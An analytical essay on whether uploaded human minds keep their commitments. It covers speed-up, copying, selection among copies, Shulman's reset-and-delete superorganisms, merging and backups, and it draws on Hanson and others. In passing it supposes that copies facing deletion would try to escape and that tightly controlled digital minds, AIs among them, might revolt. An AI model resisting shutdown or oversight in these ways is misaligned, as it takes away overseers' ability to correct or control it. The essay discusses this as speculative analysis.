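The longest simulation, Mars-500, kept six men in a 550-cubic-metre chamber for 520 days. Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2014) tracked the men's rest and activity with wrist monitors and reported on their behaviour and psychological state in *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission*. Such data can show whether confinement disturbs people's sleep or mood, but they are a poor guide to commitments, because a man can sleep well while he gradually stops caring about his family.

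Polar winter crews and prisoners in solitary confinement are harder to compare with Hanne. People compete for places at Antarctic bases, so those who go may be unusually good at living without their friends. Prisoners usually haven't chosen solitary confinement, and they lose control over their days as well as company. If a prisoner's values changed, we couldn't easily tell which loss was responsible. Solitary confinement is a good reason to worry about a lone upload's sanity, but it is weaker evidence about whether a sane and comfortable upload would keep its promises.

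All these people were also isolated for a very short time by Hanne's standards. At 1,000 times human speed, she would experience the full length of Mars-500 in twelve and a half hours of ordinary time. According to The Psychologist, cosmonauts surveyed about a journey to Mars expected problems from isolation, monotony and delays in communicating with Earth. When Mars is furthest away, a signal takes about 45 minutes to make the round trip. Hanne would wait about that long whenever someone at ordinary speed hesitated for three seconds.

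### Would a few companions be enough?

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) thought an upload cut off from the world would probably "go crazy" or attempt suicide, but that even crude fingers and eyes or ears might be enough to make its life worth living. *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy*, a response to his work, describes mental illness as the main health problem for emulations, which can't get cancer but still have minds that evolved in the Palaeolithic.

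Futurists disagree about how bad life would be for a lone, very fast upload. Pessimists point out that at a million times human speed, it would experience more than eleven days for each second outside. In just over five minutes of outside time, it would go ten years without human contact, which very few hermits have done.

The optimists reply that nobody has to run an upload alone. Forager bands were small, so a small group should be enough company for a human mind. Hardware shouldn't prevent running a group, since anyone who can afford to run one upload at 1,000 times human speed can afford to run ten at 100 times.

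This answers the worry about loneliness well but doesn't help much with commitments. The pessimists can reply that fast uploads who have one another have little reason to care about people who take days to finish a sentence. Hanne's marriage might be in more danger if she had nine charming companions than if she were lonely and looked forward to every call.

A small group can also go wrong together. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* considers a fictional room in which a year passes for every day outside, and notes that a team taking a foolish approach to its work there would have no outsiders to tell them so. The essay is about research and programming, but moral mistakes can go uncorrected in the same way. Suppose one of Hanne's companions suggests that it isn't deceptive to send slow relatives recorded replies. The others all have slow relatives and would like to believe this.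 Joris would object, but he will be asleep for another eight months of their time.

A group does have one advantage over a lone mind, which is that its members' random changes partly cancel out. In the random walk described earlier, Hanne typically moves 3.2 standard deviations in a thousand years. If she is one of ten friends who change independently and keep drawing one another back towards the group's average, that average typically moves only 3.2/√10, or about 1.0 standard deviation. With a hundred friends, it moves about 0.3. But if a persuasive member or a shared convenience moves everyone in the same direction, the changes are no longer independent and don't cancel, so the average of a hundred friends drifts as far as one person would.

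It would therefore help if the companions had different backgrounds and interests, and if some of them regularly talked to people outside. Hanson expects the opposite for many working emulations. He thinks employers would create them in teams that would mostly socialise among themselves and quickly develop their own cultures.

### Slowing down to stay in step

Unlike the people in the fictional room, an emulation can slow down to real time whenever it likes, or pause. If Hanne sends Joris a question and stops running until he answers, his reply seems to her to arrive at once.

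If she slowed down for a twenty-minute call each evening, she could still run at full speed for more than 98% of the day, and the conversation would feel normal to both of them. But she would live for almost three years between calls, and few marriages could last that way.

To see Joris more often in subjective time, Hanne has to live less between visits. Suppose he can give her three hours of every calendar day, and she wants an hour with him in each subjective day. She can then live only three subjective days per calendar day. At 1,000 times human speed, the time she spends without him in those three days takes about four minutes, and then she has to pause until he is free again. The table shows how this affects the twenty years of work left on the dictionary.

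| Time with Joris | Average speed-up, including pauses | Calendar time to finish the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| One hour per subjective day | 3 | 6 years 8 months |
| One hour per subjective week | 21 | 11 months |
| One hour per subjective month | 91 | 11 weeks |
| About 75 minutes per subjective year (no pauses) | 875 | 8 days |

A faster computer wouldn't improve the first three rows, because Joris's three hours set the limit. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to make a similar point about research. Speeding up one part of a job helps less and less, because the parts that stay slow eventually take up nearly all the time.

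Slowing down also takes her away from her fast friends. While Hanne spends three hours with Joris, they live through about four months without her. In the exchange with Henson, Jason Resch describes an extreme case in which an upload borrows a robot body to run about in real rain for a few minutes. Its family and friends, who are running a million times faster, don't see or hear from it for years. If the whole group slowed down together, they wouldn't be separated, but they would all have to give up their speed.

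An employer who wants the dictionary by next week will prefer a lexicographer who never pauses. Hanne may also lose interest in pausing, most likely when she has drifted and most needs it. On upload day, she could ask whoever runs the hardware to pause her on a fixed schedule that she can't cancel. That would protect her visits to Joris from a passing bad mood, but it would also bind her if the marriage ended for reasons she would have accepted on upload day.

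The schedule works only while Hanne has somebody to keep in step with. If Joris lives another 25 years, they would have 75 subjective years together under the first row of the table, more than most couples have. Without pauses, Hanne would be more than 20,000 years old when he died.

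## How do copies of one person come to disagree, and which copies come to dominate?

Copying Hanne avoids the problem of her outliving Joris. Suppose twenty-six copies start from one saved state on a Monday morning, and each takes one letter of the dictionary. They run at ordinary speed, so they can talk to him normally, and because they share the work they should finish well within his lifetime. But he now gets twenty-six telephone calls every evening, one from each copy.

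### Copies can want incompatible things without having changed

All twenty-six copies call Joris because they still love him. If he divides three spare hours a day equally among them, each gets just under seven minutes. Their values haven't drifted, and they would all give the same answers to a questionnaire on Monday evening.

*AGI and Lock-in* attributes conflicts like this to the human goals that are agent-relative, meaning they refer to whoever holds them. Hanne wants to be happy herself, so each of her copies wants a different person to be happy. Goals that don't refer to their holder cause less trouble. All the copies want the dictionary to exist, so when one finishes the letter K, the other twenty-five also get something they wanted.

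Most commitments contain some of each. If Hanne also wanted to complete her teacher's work herself, only one copy can satisfy that wish, because only one can write the last entry. Twenty-six copies can all obey the honesty rule, which forbids deceiving people, without interfering with one another. But the rule doesn't cover what a copy should do if another one starts playing Joris recorded replies. The marriage is the hardest to share, because each copy wants to be the person Joris is married to.

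One solution is to decide in advance who gets what. In an example about an uploaded contract lawyer, Hanson assumes that the original keeps everything unique, such as a painting, a spouse or a job, and that the copy starts from scratch. Hanne could agree to this before the copying, and every copy would remember agreeing, so the honesty rule would give each of them a reason to keep her word. But twenty-five of the twenty-six who remember making the promise would lose Joris, and they remember the wedding as well as the original does.

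Copies have an unusual advantage in settling disputes because they think alike. Oesterheld, in *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations*, imagines making nineteen copies of an emulation and having all twenty play a donation game. Suppose each of twenty Hannes has a free hour, which she can keep or give up, and each hour given up saves the others a total of two hours of work. If they all give, each ends up an hour better off. A copy who considers only the effects of her own choice will keep her hour, because by giving it up she would lose an hour without causing anyone else to give. But the other nineteen are working through the same problem with the same memories. If she takes that into account, she can expect them to decide as she does, which makes giving the better choice.

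Humans rarely face anyone similar enough for this argument to apply. Oesterheld expects emulations to take it more seriously because they will often deal with recent copies, though he thinks it may not matter much in practice. The argument also works only when everyone can do the same thing. If the twenty-six copies all reason identically about who should call Joris at seven o'clock, either all of them call or none do. They need something to tell them apart, such as a numbered lottery ticket.

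After the lottery, the copies' lives differ. One copy talks to Joris every Sunday, while another lost and may find that easier to bear if she teaches herself to want him less. If she succeeds, a conflict between identical people will have changed what one of them wants.

### What identical twins can tell us

Even copies who never compete will have different experiences. The Hanne working on the letter B interviews a generous old fisherman, and the Hanne working on S spends months with an informant who invents words to amuse himself. Identical twins are the closest human counterpart, since they start with almost the same genes and then live separate lives.

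In *A behavior genetic study of the connection between social values and personality* (2011), Schermer, Vernon and colleagues asked young adults to rank two lists of 18 values by importance. They combined the rankings into seven broader scores and compared 93 pairs of identical twins with 50 same-sex pairs of fraternal twins. The last column below converts each correlation between identical twins into a typical difference, using the formula √(2(1−r)) from the earlier comparison of a person with her past self. Two people picked at random typically differ by 1.41 on this scale.

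| Value | Correlation, identical twins | Correlation, fraternal twins | Typical difference between identical twins (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial values | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
| Self-direction | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.97 |
| Security | 0.47 | 0.18 | 1.03 |
| Achievement | 0.45 | 0.19 | 1.05 |
| Maturity | 0.44 | 0.09 | 1.06 |
| Restrictive conformity | 0.43 | 0.20 | 1.07 |
| Enjoyment | 0.37 | 0.22 | 1.12 |

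By their early twenties, then, identical twins, who usually grew up in the same home, differ in most of these values about three quarters as much as strangers do. Some of that difference is measurement error. Answers meant to measure the same value were only weakly correlated, and *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* explains that twin studies count measurement error among the things that make identical twins different.

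Larger collections of evidence also suggest that genes leave plenty of room for experience to shape values. *Beyond culture and the family* (2020), a review of all published twin studies of values, found significant heritabilities from 24.5% to 85.7%, where heritability is the share of the differences between people that goes with differences in their genes. The family environment that twins share generally mattered less, but experiences particular to one twin contributed to every value. Genes may contribute almost nothing to some attitudes. *Genetic Influences Are Virtually Absent for Trust* (Van Lange, Vinkhuyzen and Posthuma, 2014) based that conclusion on a sample of 1,012. If trust depends almost entirely on experience, the Hanne who spent months with the liar may end up with a different view of people from the Hanne who met the fisherman.

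Hanson predicted in 1994 that copies would also diverge on purpose. He claimed that identical twins who live together differ much more than twins reared apart, and inferred that an upload with a million copies would try even harder to be different, including in its values. The best-known evidence contradicts the claim about twins. Bouchard (1990) tested more than 100 sets of twins or triplets reared apart, each for a week, and reported that identical twins reared apart were about as similar as those reared together in personality, interests and social attitudes. A Macmillan psychology textbook gives a correlation of about 0.5 for the separated twins on various personality measures. Hanson could still be right about uploads, because a person with a million doubles has much more reason to try to stand out than a person with one.

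Comparisons with twins probably overstate how much copies would change. Twins share genes, but Hanne's copies also start with the same adult memories and the same marriage to Joris. Twins also live separate lives through childhood and adolescence, when people change fastest, while Hanne's copies separate at 54, in the most stable age group.

In other respects, twins may make copies look too stable. No twin has lived at a different speed from the other, or in a world that somebody else designed. Twins also influence each other. Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026), in *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, studied the part of American twins' earnings that depends on which firm employs them. Its estimated heritability was substantial, but fell a long way when they excluded pairs working at the same firm. Some of the similarity attributed to shared genes may therefore come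 from keeping in touch, and copies who stopped doing so would lose that part of their similarity.

For predicting how a group of copies would diverge, it is most useful to know whether twins change in the same direction, but fewer studies have examined this. *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* covers traits such as lack of guilt and lack of concern for others. Experiences that twins didn't share accounted for 43.2% of the differences in how fast these traits changed between childhood and adolescence. The other 57% or so came from genes and shared surroundings, which identical twins have in common, so their rates of change would correlate at about 0.57. However, these twins were children growing up together, and middle-aged copies in separate jobs would probably have less in common.

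Beam and Sharp (2024), in *Person-Environment Fit Underlying Personality Development in Middle and Late Adulthood*, followed Swedish twins through ages 36 to 91 and found that their surroundings tended to maintain the differences within a pair rather than intensify them. The effects of separate experience still accumulate over a lifetime, until they explain more of the differences between people than genes do, according to *The importance of genotype-by-age interactions for the development of repeatable behavior*, which summarises earlier twin research.

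### Copying cancels only the changes that copies don't share

The results on correlated change suggest a simple model. Let σ be the standard deviation of the change in one copy's commitment over some period, and let ρ be the correlation between the changes in any two copies. If ρ is 0, the copies change independently, and if it is 1, they all change together.

The variance of an average is the sum of all the variances and covariances divided by N², where N is the number of copies. There are N variances of σ² and N(N−1) covariances of ρσ². Adding them and dividing gives

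Variance of the group average = σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)/N]

As N grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first doesn't change. The typical difference between two copies is σ√(2(1−ρ)), however many copies there are. The table gives all the results as multiples of σ.

| Correlation ρ | Movement of the average, 10 copies | Movement of the average, 10,000 copies | Typical difference between two copies |
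|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 1.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 1.34 |
| 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

The ten friends who kept a fast Hanne company did well because they were in the top row. With ρ at 0.3, the drift of the average is 0.61σ for ten copies and still 0.55σ for 10,000. The average of those 10,000 copies is about as steady as that of three or four people who change independently.

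In the random walk described earlier, where a person moves 0.1 standard deviations in a typical year, σ reaches one standard deviation after a century. The average of a large group of Hannes would then have moved by about 0.55 standard deviations, and any two of them would typically differ by about 1.2. They would probably argue a good deal, which might worry an observer. But the observer would have to compare them with Hanne as she was on upload day to detect the movement they share, because comparing them with one another reveals only their differences.

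Hanne's copies can drift in the same direction because they share surroundings, such as an employer and the news they follow. They can also do so because they share her weaknesses. If she tends to excuse a deception when it saves somebody trouble, every copy who thinks of sending Joris a recorded reply will be tempted to send it, even if the copies have never discussed it.

Agreement among the copies may also be a bad sign, because they may have drifted in the same direction. When the correlation between their drifts rises from ρ = 0.3 to ρ = 0.9, the typical difference between two copies falls from 1.18σ to 0.45σ, but the drift of a large group's average rises from 0.55σ to 0.95σ. Having many copies then gives much less protection against drift.

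### Talking to people who already agree

When people who lean the same way discuss an issue, the group can shift further in that direction, an effect social psychologists call group polarisation. In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni asked small groups of French students for their opinions of President de Gaulle and of Americans. The students began mildly favourable to de Gaulle and mildly unfavourable to Americans. After discussion, they were more favourable to de Gaulle and more unfavourable to Americans.

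David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie ran a later experiment in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Residents discussed climate change, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in small groups with others from their own city, and recorded their opinions privately before and afterwards. Boulder's groups generally moved to the left and those from Colorado Springs to the right, and people within a group came to agree more closely.

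Psychologists usually give two explanations. In a group that leans one way, most of the arguments also lean that way, so each member hears new reasons for what they already thought. People also like to be at least as committed as the others to whatever the group admires. A 1986 review by Daniel Isenberg found support for both, with somewhat larger effects for the exchange of arguments.

For new copies, that exchange should have little effect. On Monday morning, no Hanne knows an argument that the others don't. Each will later come across new arguments but judge them with the same tastes as the other twenty-five, so an argument that persuades one will probably persuade most of them. They may also treat their agreement as stronger evidence than it is. Agreement among ten colleagues is some evidence for a conclusion because they might have made different mistakes, whereas ten recent copies would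 mostly have made the same one.

Polarisation can exaggerate a commitment as well as erode it. Hanne leans strongly towards honesty, so her copies might talk themselves into a stricter rule than hers, under which planning a surprise party for Joris counts as deceiving him. The Hanne of upload day would find this rule ridiculous, so adopting it would also be value drift, even though the copies would say they had only become more faithful to her.

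These experiments are weak evidence about what happens over years of living together. They measured opinions shortly after brief discussions, mostly on public questions, and some of the change in opinion may have faded by the following week. The crew's values didn't converge in the 105-day space simulation, but the crew members were different people to start with, and nobody has tested a group whose members share all their memories.

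### A value can spread without persuading anyone

Unlike the changes described so far, selection can shift what a group of copies values without changing any individual copy's mind. This happens, for example, when an employer makes more copies only of those who prefer paid translation to the dictionary. It also happens when copies with a particular preference are only slightly more likely to be copied.

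Suppose that one copy in a hundred prefers translation and the rest prefer lexicography. Translation earns money, which buys hardware for more copies, so the translators gain 10% relative to the lexicographers in each round of copying. For the ratio of translators to lexicographers to go from 1 to 99 to 99 to 1, it has to grow 9,801-fold, which takes ln(9,801)/ln(1.1), or about 96, rounds.

| Cycle | Share preferring translation |
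|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 24 | 9% |
| 48 | 50% |
| 72 | 91% |
| 96 | 99% |

For the first two dozen cycles, the translators remain a small minority that everyone else can ignore. No copy ever changes her mind, so a psychologist who interviewed every copy at the beginning and end of her life would find no drift.

The size of the advantage matters more than how rare the value is at the start. With an advantage of 1% per cycle, the same spread takes about 924 cycles, and with 50% it takes 23. If only one copy in a million prefers translation at first, an advantage of 10% still spreads the preference to 99% of the group in about 193 cycles. In human generations of 25 years, 96 cycles would take 2,400 years, but with weekly copying they take less than two years.

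Whether Hanne should mind depends partly on what happens to the lexicographers. If 99 of them replace themselves exactly in each cycle while one translator's line grows by 10%, then after 96 cycles there are still 99 lexicographers working contentedly on the dictionary, but there are also about 9,400 translators. If the group then votes on how to spend its money, the translators will outvote the lexicographers. As many copies as before share Hanne's commitment to the dictionary, but it no longer determines what they all do together.

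Selection acts on the differences that arise as copies diverge. The geneticist George Price showed in 1970 that selection changes a group's average for a trait by the covariance between that trait and the relative number of descendants. Suppose a copy gets 10% more copies than average for each standard deviation by which its taste for paid work exceeds the group's average. Selection then raises the average taste for paid work by 0.1 standard deviations each cycle.

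With σ equal to one standard deviation and ρ equal to 0.3, that variance is 0.7, so the average moves 0.07 standard deviations per cycle. In eight cycles, it moves about as far as shared drift would typically move it in a century, as long as the copies keep developing new differences. Independent changes no longer cancel out in the average, because selection keeps the advantageous ones. Selection has very little to act on among recent copies. After one year of separate life, the variance is about 0.007, so the average moves less than a thousandth of a standard deviation per cycle.

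### Hanson's argument that values will evolve again

Hanson argued in 1994 that copying would make Darwinian evolution a strong influence on human values again. If children can inherit values from their parents, he reasoned, then over enough generations people should come to have the values that produce the most descendants. He mentions the Hutterites, a religious group in North America who averaged nine children per family for a century. But people reproduce so slowly that the last few centuries contain only about a dozen generations, and the world has changed too fast for evolution to keep up.

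Uploads would remove the delay, because a copy needs no upbringing or training and can start work at once to pay for the hardware it runs on. It also receives its parent's values far more reliably than a child does, including values the parent acquired recently. The number of copies would then depend mostly on who was willing to pay for them and who tried to prevent them.

His example is a contract lawyer who is willing to be copied if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living on what it could earn. Another lawyer might set a higher minimum, but as long as a few capable uploads accept low pay and nobody stops them, they keep making copies until wages fall to the lowest level any of them accepts. Lawyers who require higher pay lose their jobs, and a large share of all contract lawyers end up as copies of one person.

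Hanson expects the dominant values to be those of the few initial uploads who were most willing to work hard for little pay. After that, the dominant values can evolve only as fast as individuals' values change with age or hardship. Investors might speed this up by looking for capable people whose values change unusually easily and lending them money to copy themselves.

Most of this selection is between different people. It could leave Hanne's copies outnumbered by millions of lawyers without favouring any of her copies over the others. What happens to her own commitments depends on which of her copies would get the loans.

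Hanson expects selection among uploads to favour, in the long run, whatever earns the highest return for a whole lineage. That includes some spending on rest if rest makes people more productive, but he expects other "frills" to disappear. He thinks uploads who copied themselves recklessly would multiply for a while, then lose out in both wealth and numbers. He also expects attitudes to death to change. A short-lived copy would lose only what had happened since the last copy was made, and would regard its end as something like forgetting a party because it had been too drunk.

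By this standard, the dictionary would probably do badly unless somebody pays for it. The honesty rule might do well, because Hanson thinks a large family of standardised workers would have an advantage in building a reputation. Clients who had hired one honest Hanne would know what to expect from the next. But they would reward only the honesty they could observe, so a copy who was truthful with clients but deceived Joris would do at least as well as one who was truthful with everybody.

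Selection could favour or disfavour copies who stay married to Joris. Oesterheld, drawing on Hanson's later book, notes that productive people tend to be married and conscientious, and that selection for productivity should make such people common among emulations. This suggests that selection would favour being married, but not necessarily to Joris. A husband who needs three hours a day of attention at ordinary speed takes more time away from work than one who works in the next virtual office.

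Oesterheld also thinks that strong selection for copies who accept short lives could lead emulations to see the clan (all the copies of one person) as what matters morally, much as some people care more about a species than about its individual members. This would reduce conflict among Hanne's copies over self-regarding goals, because copies who think this way would care less about which of them is happy. It would also be a considerable change from the original Hanne, who cared what happened to her in particular.

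All these predictions depend on a free market in copies. Oesterheld expects more regulation than Hanson does, and says such arguments should shift probabilities by single percentage points at most. That seems about right for specific predictions, such as who will marry whom. The arithmetic of selection is much more certain, but it applies only if values affect how often people get copied.

### Selection, variety and drift in whole cultures

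Hanson returned to the subject much later in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. By then he worried mainly about cultures. Some norms and status markers are hard for one person to change while everyone around them keeps the old ones. He argues that these improve mainly when cultures with bad norms shrink and others replace them. Compared with a few centuries ago, human cultures now change faster from within, face weaker selection and differ less from one another. He suspects they are therefore drifting towards norms that serve them badly, and gives falling fertility as an example.

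He then asks whether digital minds, including AIs as well as emulations, would have the same problem. Selection would probably be much stronger. Their makers could produce new minds faster than the economy could grow, so wages would fall to subsistence, and a culture with bad norms could perish from poverty, disease or war, as human cultures used to. One reader objected in the comments that these dangers, especially disease, should be easy to prevent in a virtual world, but a copy that can't pay for its hardware will still stop running.

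Hanson thinks the cultures of digital minds could become either more or less varied. Cheap travel and communication would push them towards a single culture, but different groups might handle the transition differently and end up with different norms. He sees no reason to expect the natural rate of drift within a culture to change much relative to the faster pace of everything else. If digital minds inherit both our reluctance to change things and our admiration for cultural activists, their cultures should drift much as ours do.

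This differs from Hanson's assessment in 1994, when he expected copies to go out of their way to be different. He thinks we should accept digital minds' changes of value, and he counts it in their favour that strong selection among cultures might correct norms that lead to ruin. That prospect is better for a civilisation than for Hanne, because selection would correct norms towards whatever survives, and a culture can flourish without a dictionary of a dying dialect.

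Hanson adds that frightened humans might control digital minds too tightly for them to form separate cultures. He dislikes this idea, partly because civilisation as a whole would keep drifting until the digital minds revolted. But the same controls would weaken selection among the copies.

### When selection is weak

Selection within a family of copies is weakest when the copies don't decide how many more to make. Hanson suggests that some families might centralise these decisions to keep up the price of their work. If one owner controls the copying and makes the same number of copies of each Hanne, the translators among them have no more descendants than the lexicographers. The same is true if the owner starts every new copy from the original saved state, as in the copy "superorganisms" that Carl Shulman has described.

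A single owner can also make selection much stronger. The employer who multiplied only the translators may not have cared about the copies' values and may have just kept the ones who earned the most money. Central control protects Hanne's commitments only if the owner doesn't choose copies by their results, or makes sure that copies don't have to give up the dictionary to get good results.

A copy's success might not depend on its values. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that if AI systems were equally good at practical tasks whatever their final goals, most of the tendency for some values to outcompete others would disappear. A Hanne who translated only to pay for the dictionary could in principle work as hard as one who loved translating. This is less likely with human minds, because people usually work better at what they enjoy. The Hanne who paid for the dictionary would also have less money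 left for new copies.

Chance also protects the original values early on. Suppose each copy retires at the end of a cycle and leaves behind a random number of successors, averaging 1 for a lexicographer and 1.1 for a translator. If that number follows a Poisson distribution, as in the standard model of such lineages, a line that begins with a single translator dies out about 82% of the time. Most useful new values would therefore disappear before anybody noticed them. But in a family of a million, many copies would discover translation independently, and at least one of their lines would probably survive.

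Control over copying also has to be complete. Hanson warns that pirates who steal a single copy of an upload might make millions more and force them to work in hidden places. The pirates would have no reason to copy every Hanne equally, and would probably make the most copies of whichever one resisted least.

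## Can resets, backups and voting among copies hold values in place?

If an owner starts every new copy of Hanne from the same saved state, the copies can't pass on tastes they have acquired. Giving each copy a short life also leaves her little time to acquire any. Shulman proposed both measures in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010).

### Shulman's short-lived copies

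Applied to Hanne, the proposal works like this:

1. The owner saves Hanne's state regularly and picks a moment when she was at her best, say nine o'clock on a morning when she had slept well and was looking forward to her work.
2. Testers start copies from that state and find out what they are loyal to, using psychological tests, staged situations and direct inspection of the running software. All the copies begin with the same motives, so results from some of them apply to the rest.
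3. The owner starts as many copies as the work requires and runs each for a short time, such as an hour.
4. The owner deletes each copy and uses the freed hardware to start another from the same state.

Shulman's first reason for this is that people spend much of their lives tired, bored or asleep, and workers who are always at their best might get several times as much done on the same hardware. His second is that copies who last only an hour have almost no chance to change their values, so an owner could have any number of workers with the same motives for as long as the saved state survives.

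Some jobs take longer than an hour to learn, so Shulman suggests taking a new snapshot after the learning. One Hanne might spend three months on the dialect's verbs, and the owner would then save her and start thousands of copies who each write one entry. But those copies also inherit any other ways she changed during the three months. After six successive snapshots, the newest copies start out a year and a half older than Hanne was on upload day, so frequent resets don't stop her from drifting.

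Choosing which snapshot to use can also reintroduce selection. Shulman suggests training thousands or millions of copies in different ways, using the best performers as the template for the next generation and deleting the rest. If copies who prefer paid translation perform best, the template will soon be a copy with that preference, even if no copy lives long enough to change her own mind.

### Who would agree to be deleted?

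A copy who wants to go on living has a reason to escape, so the scheme needs copies who accept deletion. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of related emulations like this, who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. He compares it with multicellular bodies and colonies of social insects.

Shulman thinks several beliefs could make a person willing to be deleted. One is Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is "Relation R" rather than personal identity. Relation R consists of direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, and overlapping chains of them. Someone who cares only about psychological similarity could see deletion after an hour as the loss of an hour's memories. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a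 third thought or leaned towards thinking that the person survives, and slightly fewer that the person dies.

As Shulman notes, the survey asked about a successor, whereas a deleted Hanne's replacement is more like a sister. The person who steps out of the machine remembers stepping in, but the next Hanne remembers nothing of the deleted copy's hour, because both started from the same nine o'clock state. A philosopher could therefore use the machine and still object to being deleted, without contradiction.

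Other people might regard deletion as death and accept it anyway. Shulman imagines a soldier who would die for her country a hundred million times if other copies would carry on her projects and commitments. A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, might agree to be deleted and replaced by a copy who would do more good.

Hanne could perhaps accept this for the dictionary, because any copy can finish it. She could hardly accept it for her marriage, which her copies can't share. The people most willing to join a superorganism are therefore those with few commitments that copies can't share, so a recruiter might not choose Hanne.

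The recruiter could also try to make Hanne more willing to be deleted. Shulman expects training to strengthen this willingness, and points out that even a selfish person has a reason to want it for her copies. If Hanne is about to become two people and cares equally about both, her wishes are best served if each of them also cares equally about both. But she would then be protecting her values by first changing one of them, and whether that counts as drift depends on what she thought of the change on upload day.

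### Hanson's reply

Hanson (2011), in *Shulman On Superorgs*, objects that allowing only brief copies of a single central mind could greatly reduce innovation. Copies who work on different tasks adapt to those tasks, and there may be no easy way to combine what they have learned in one mind. The Hanne with the best average skill across phonetics, grammar and interviewing may be much worse at each than a copy who has spent ten years on that skill.

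Written notes would help only for a while. Suppose the owner resets Hanne every week, each copy works a 40-hour week, and reading up on each earlier week's work takes half an hour. By week 81 she spends the whole week reading. The eighty copies before her do 1,620 hours of new work in total, which is less than a year's work, and the dictionary needs twenty years. She could write shorter notes or read only the relevant ones, but much of a lexicographer's skill is an ear for the language, which is hard to put in notes.

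Hanson also thinks that ordinary contracts, trade and property rights would achieve most of the coordination that Shulman wants. Before her life begins, a copy can agree to its terms, for example that she starts with certain resources and that her life ends when she can no longer pay for hardware. Copies need property rights anyway, to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them, so applying the same rules among themselves would take little extra effort. Hanson accepts that many copies of one highly trained worker would find it somewhat easier to agree on values, but he doubts that this would extend to whole civilisations, since human teams and firms share values more closely than nations do.

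They disagree mostly about how emulations would cooperate, and Hanson makes a strong case for contracts on that question. Contracts are less useful to someone who wants to keep her values, because a contract could require a copy to finish the letter K and telephone Joris every Sunday, but not to love him.

More importantly here, Hanson also suspects that Shulman assumes a mind's values fit into something like a small file, which would take few resources to store and to use in every part of a large system. He doubts that anyone can separate the values of a large mind from the rest of it. If he is right, the only way to restore Hanne's values is to restore all of her, which also erases what she has learned since the backup was made.

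### Merging the copies

If two copies could merge, neither would have to lose what she had learned. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, describe merging as the reverse of a split-brain operation. In that operation, surgeons cut the 200 to 250 million fibres that connect the two halves of the brain, and the halves then behave like two minds with separate knowledge and preferences. Joining two living brains would take millions of artificial connections, but joining two uploads should be easier, because in software a link between neurons in two emulations might be no different from a link within one.

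The two minds wouldn't understand each other right away. Each part of the brain has to learn what signals from other parts mean, and Sotala and Valpola expect that joining a brain to an artificial extension of itself would take at least days, and more likely months or years. Recent copies might learn faster because their brains would still be nearly identical.

Merging could itself cause drift. Even minds that share their main preferences might acquire unpredictable new ones by merging. They might also discover disagreements only afterwards. In the paper's example, two minds merge to promote communism, then find that one wants Leninism and the other Maoism. They may then want to separate, but whether they could do so without serious damage is an open question. An enemy could also exploit merging by altering a stolen copy and sending her back to join the others.

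At best, the merged Hanne's commitments would be an average of her copies' commitments, including any drift they share.

Hanne might prefer to transfer only memories. Sotala and Valpola ask whether memories and knowledge can move from one mind to another without values and goals, and leave the question open. If they can, resets would lose much less, because each fresh Hanne could receive last week's findings without the change in her values. But the two may be hard to separate. The copy who worked on the letter S discovered that her informant had been inventing words. The dictionary needs that fact, but learning it also made her less trusting.

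### What error correction protects

The simplest safeguard is a backup, a saved state that nobody runs unless something goes wrong. Computers can preserve it almost perfectly. Suppose each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping before the next check, and the machine keeps three copies and restores the majority value. The bit ends up wrong only if at least two copies flip, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance of an error is about one in a hundred thousand trillion. Other error-correcting codes achieve similar reliability with less extra storage.

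These figures hold only if errors are independent. *AGI and Lock-in* gives the example of a meteor that hits a computer and destroys every bit at once. Keeping backups in several distant places protects against this, unless a disaster destroys all of them before anyone can replace the first one lost.

Error correction keeps the saved Hanne intact because she isn't thinking, but it can't stop a running Hanne from learning different values. Suppose three computers run her in step, feed her the same experiences and compare results after every calculation. If one computer makes a mistake, the other two outvote it. But if she slowly falls out of love with Joris, she does so identically on all three, and the comparisons find no error because they only detect faults in how the emulation runs.

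A backup helps with this kind of change only if somebody decides to use it. If Hanne no longer loves Joris, she is unlikely to ask the operator to restore a backup of herself that does.

### Asking the Hanne of upload day

The institution could instead use the saved state as a judge. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests storing a goal as a mind, restarting that mind from its saved state whenever a difficult question comes up, and asking what it thinks. Unlike a letter, the Hanne saved on upload day can listen to a recorded reply and give her opinion of it.

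Suppose twenty-six copies take turns phoning Joris, and he hasn't asked which one he is talking to. Does the honesty rule require them to tell him? A fresh Hanne can't answer until somebody explains the copies, the lottery for Sunday's call and how Joris has reacted so far. She may say it doesn't matter if she first hears how much he enjoys the calls, but she may be horrified if she first hears about the evening he mentioned a private joke and the caller didn't understand it.

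The essay therefore recommends starting several fresh copies, giving them the facts in different orders, and letting some of them advise on how to inform the others. The copies can compare their conclusions. This reduces the influence of whoever writes the explanation but doesn't remove it, since somebody still has to choose the facts.

The working copies would only need to want to do what the Hanne of upload day would recommend, have a fair idea of what that was, and ask when they were unsure. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that a motive like this would be easier to check than agreement with a complicated set of values. Such a motive would also prevent quarrels between copies who interpret the honesty rule differently. The drawback is that everyone then depends on one source, so the essay suggests having several interpreters who settle their disagreements before anyone acts.

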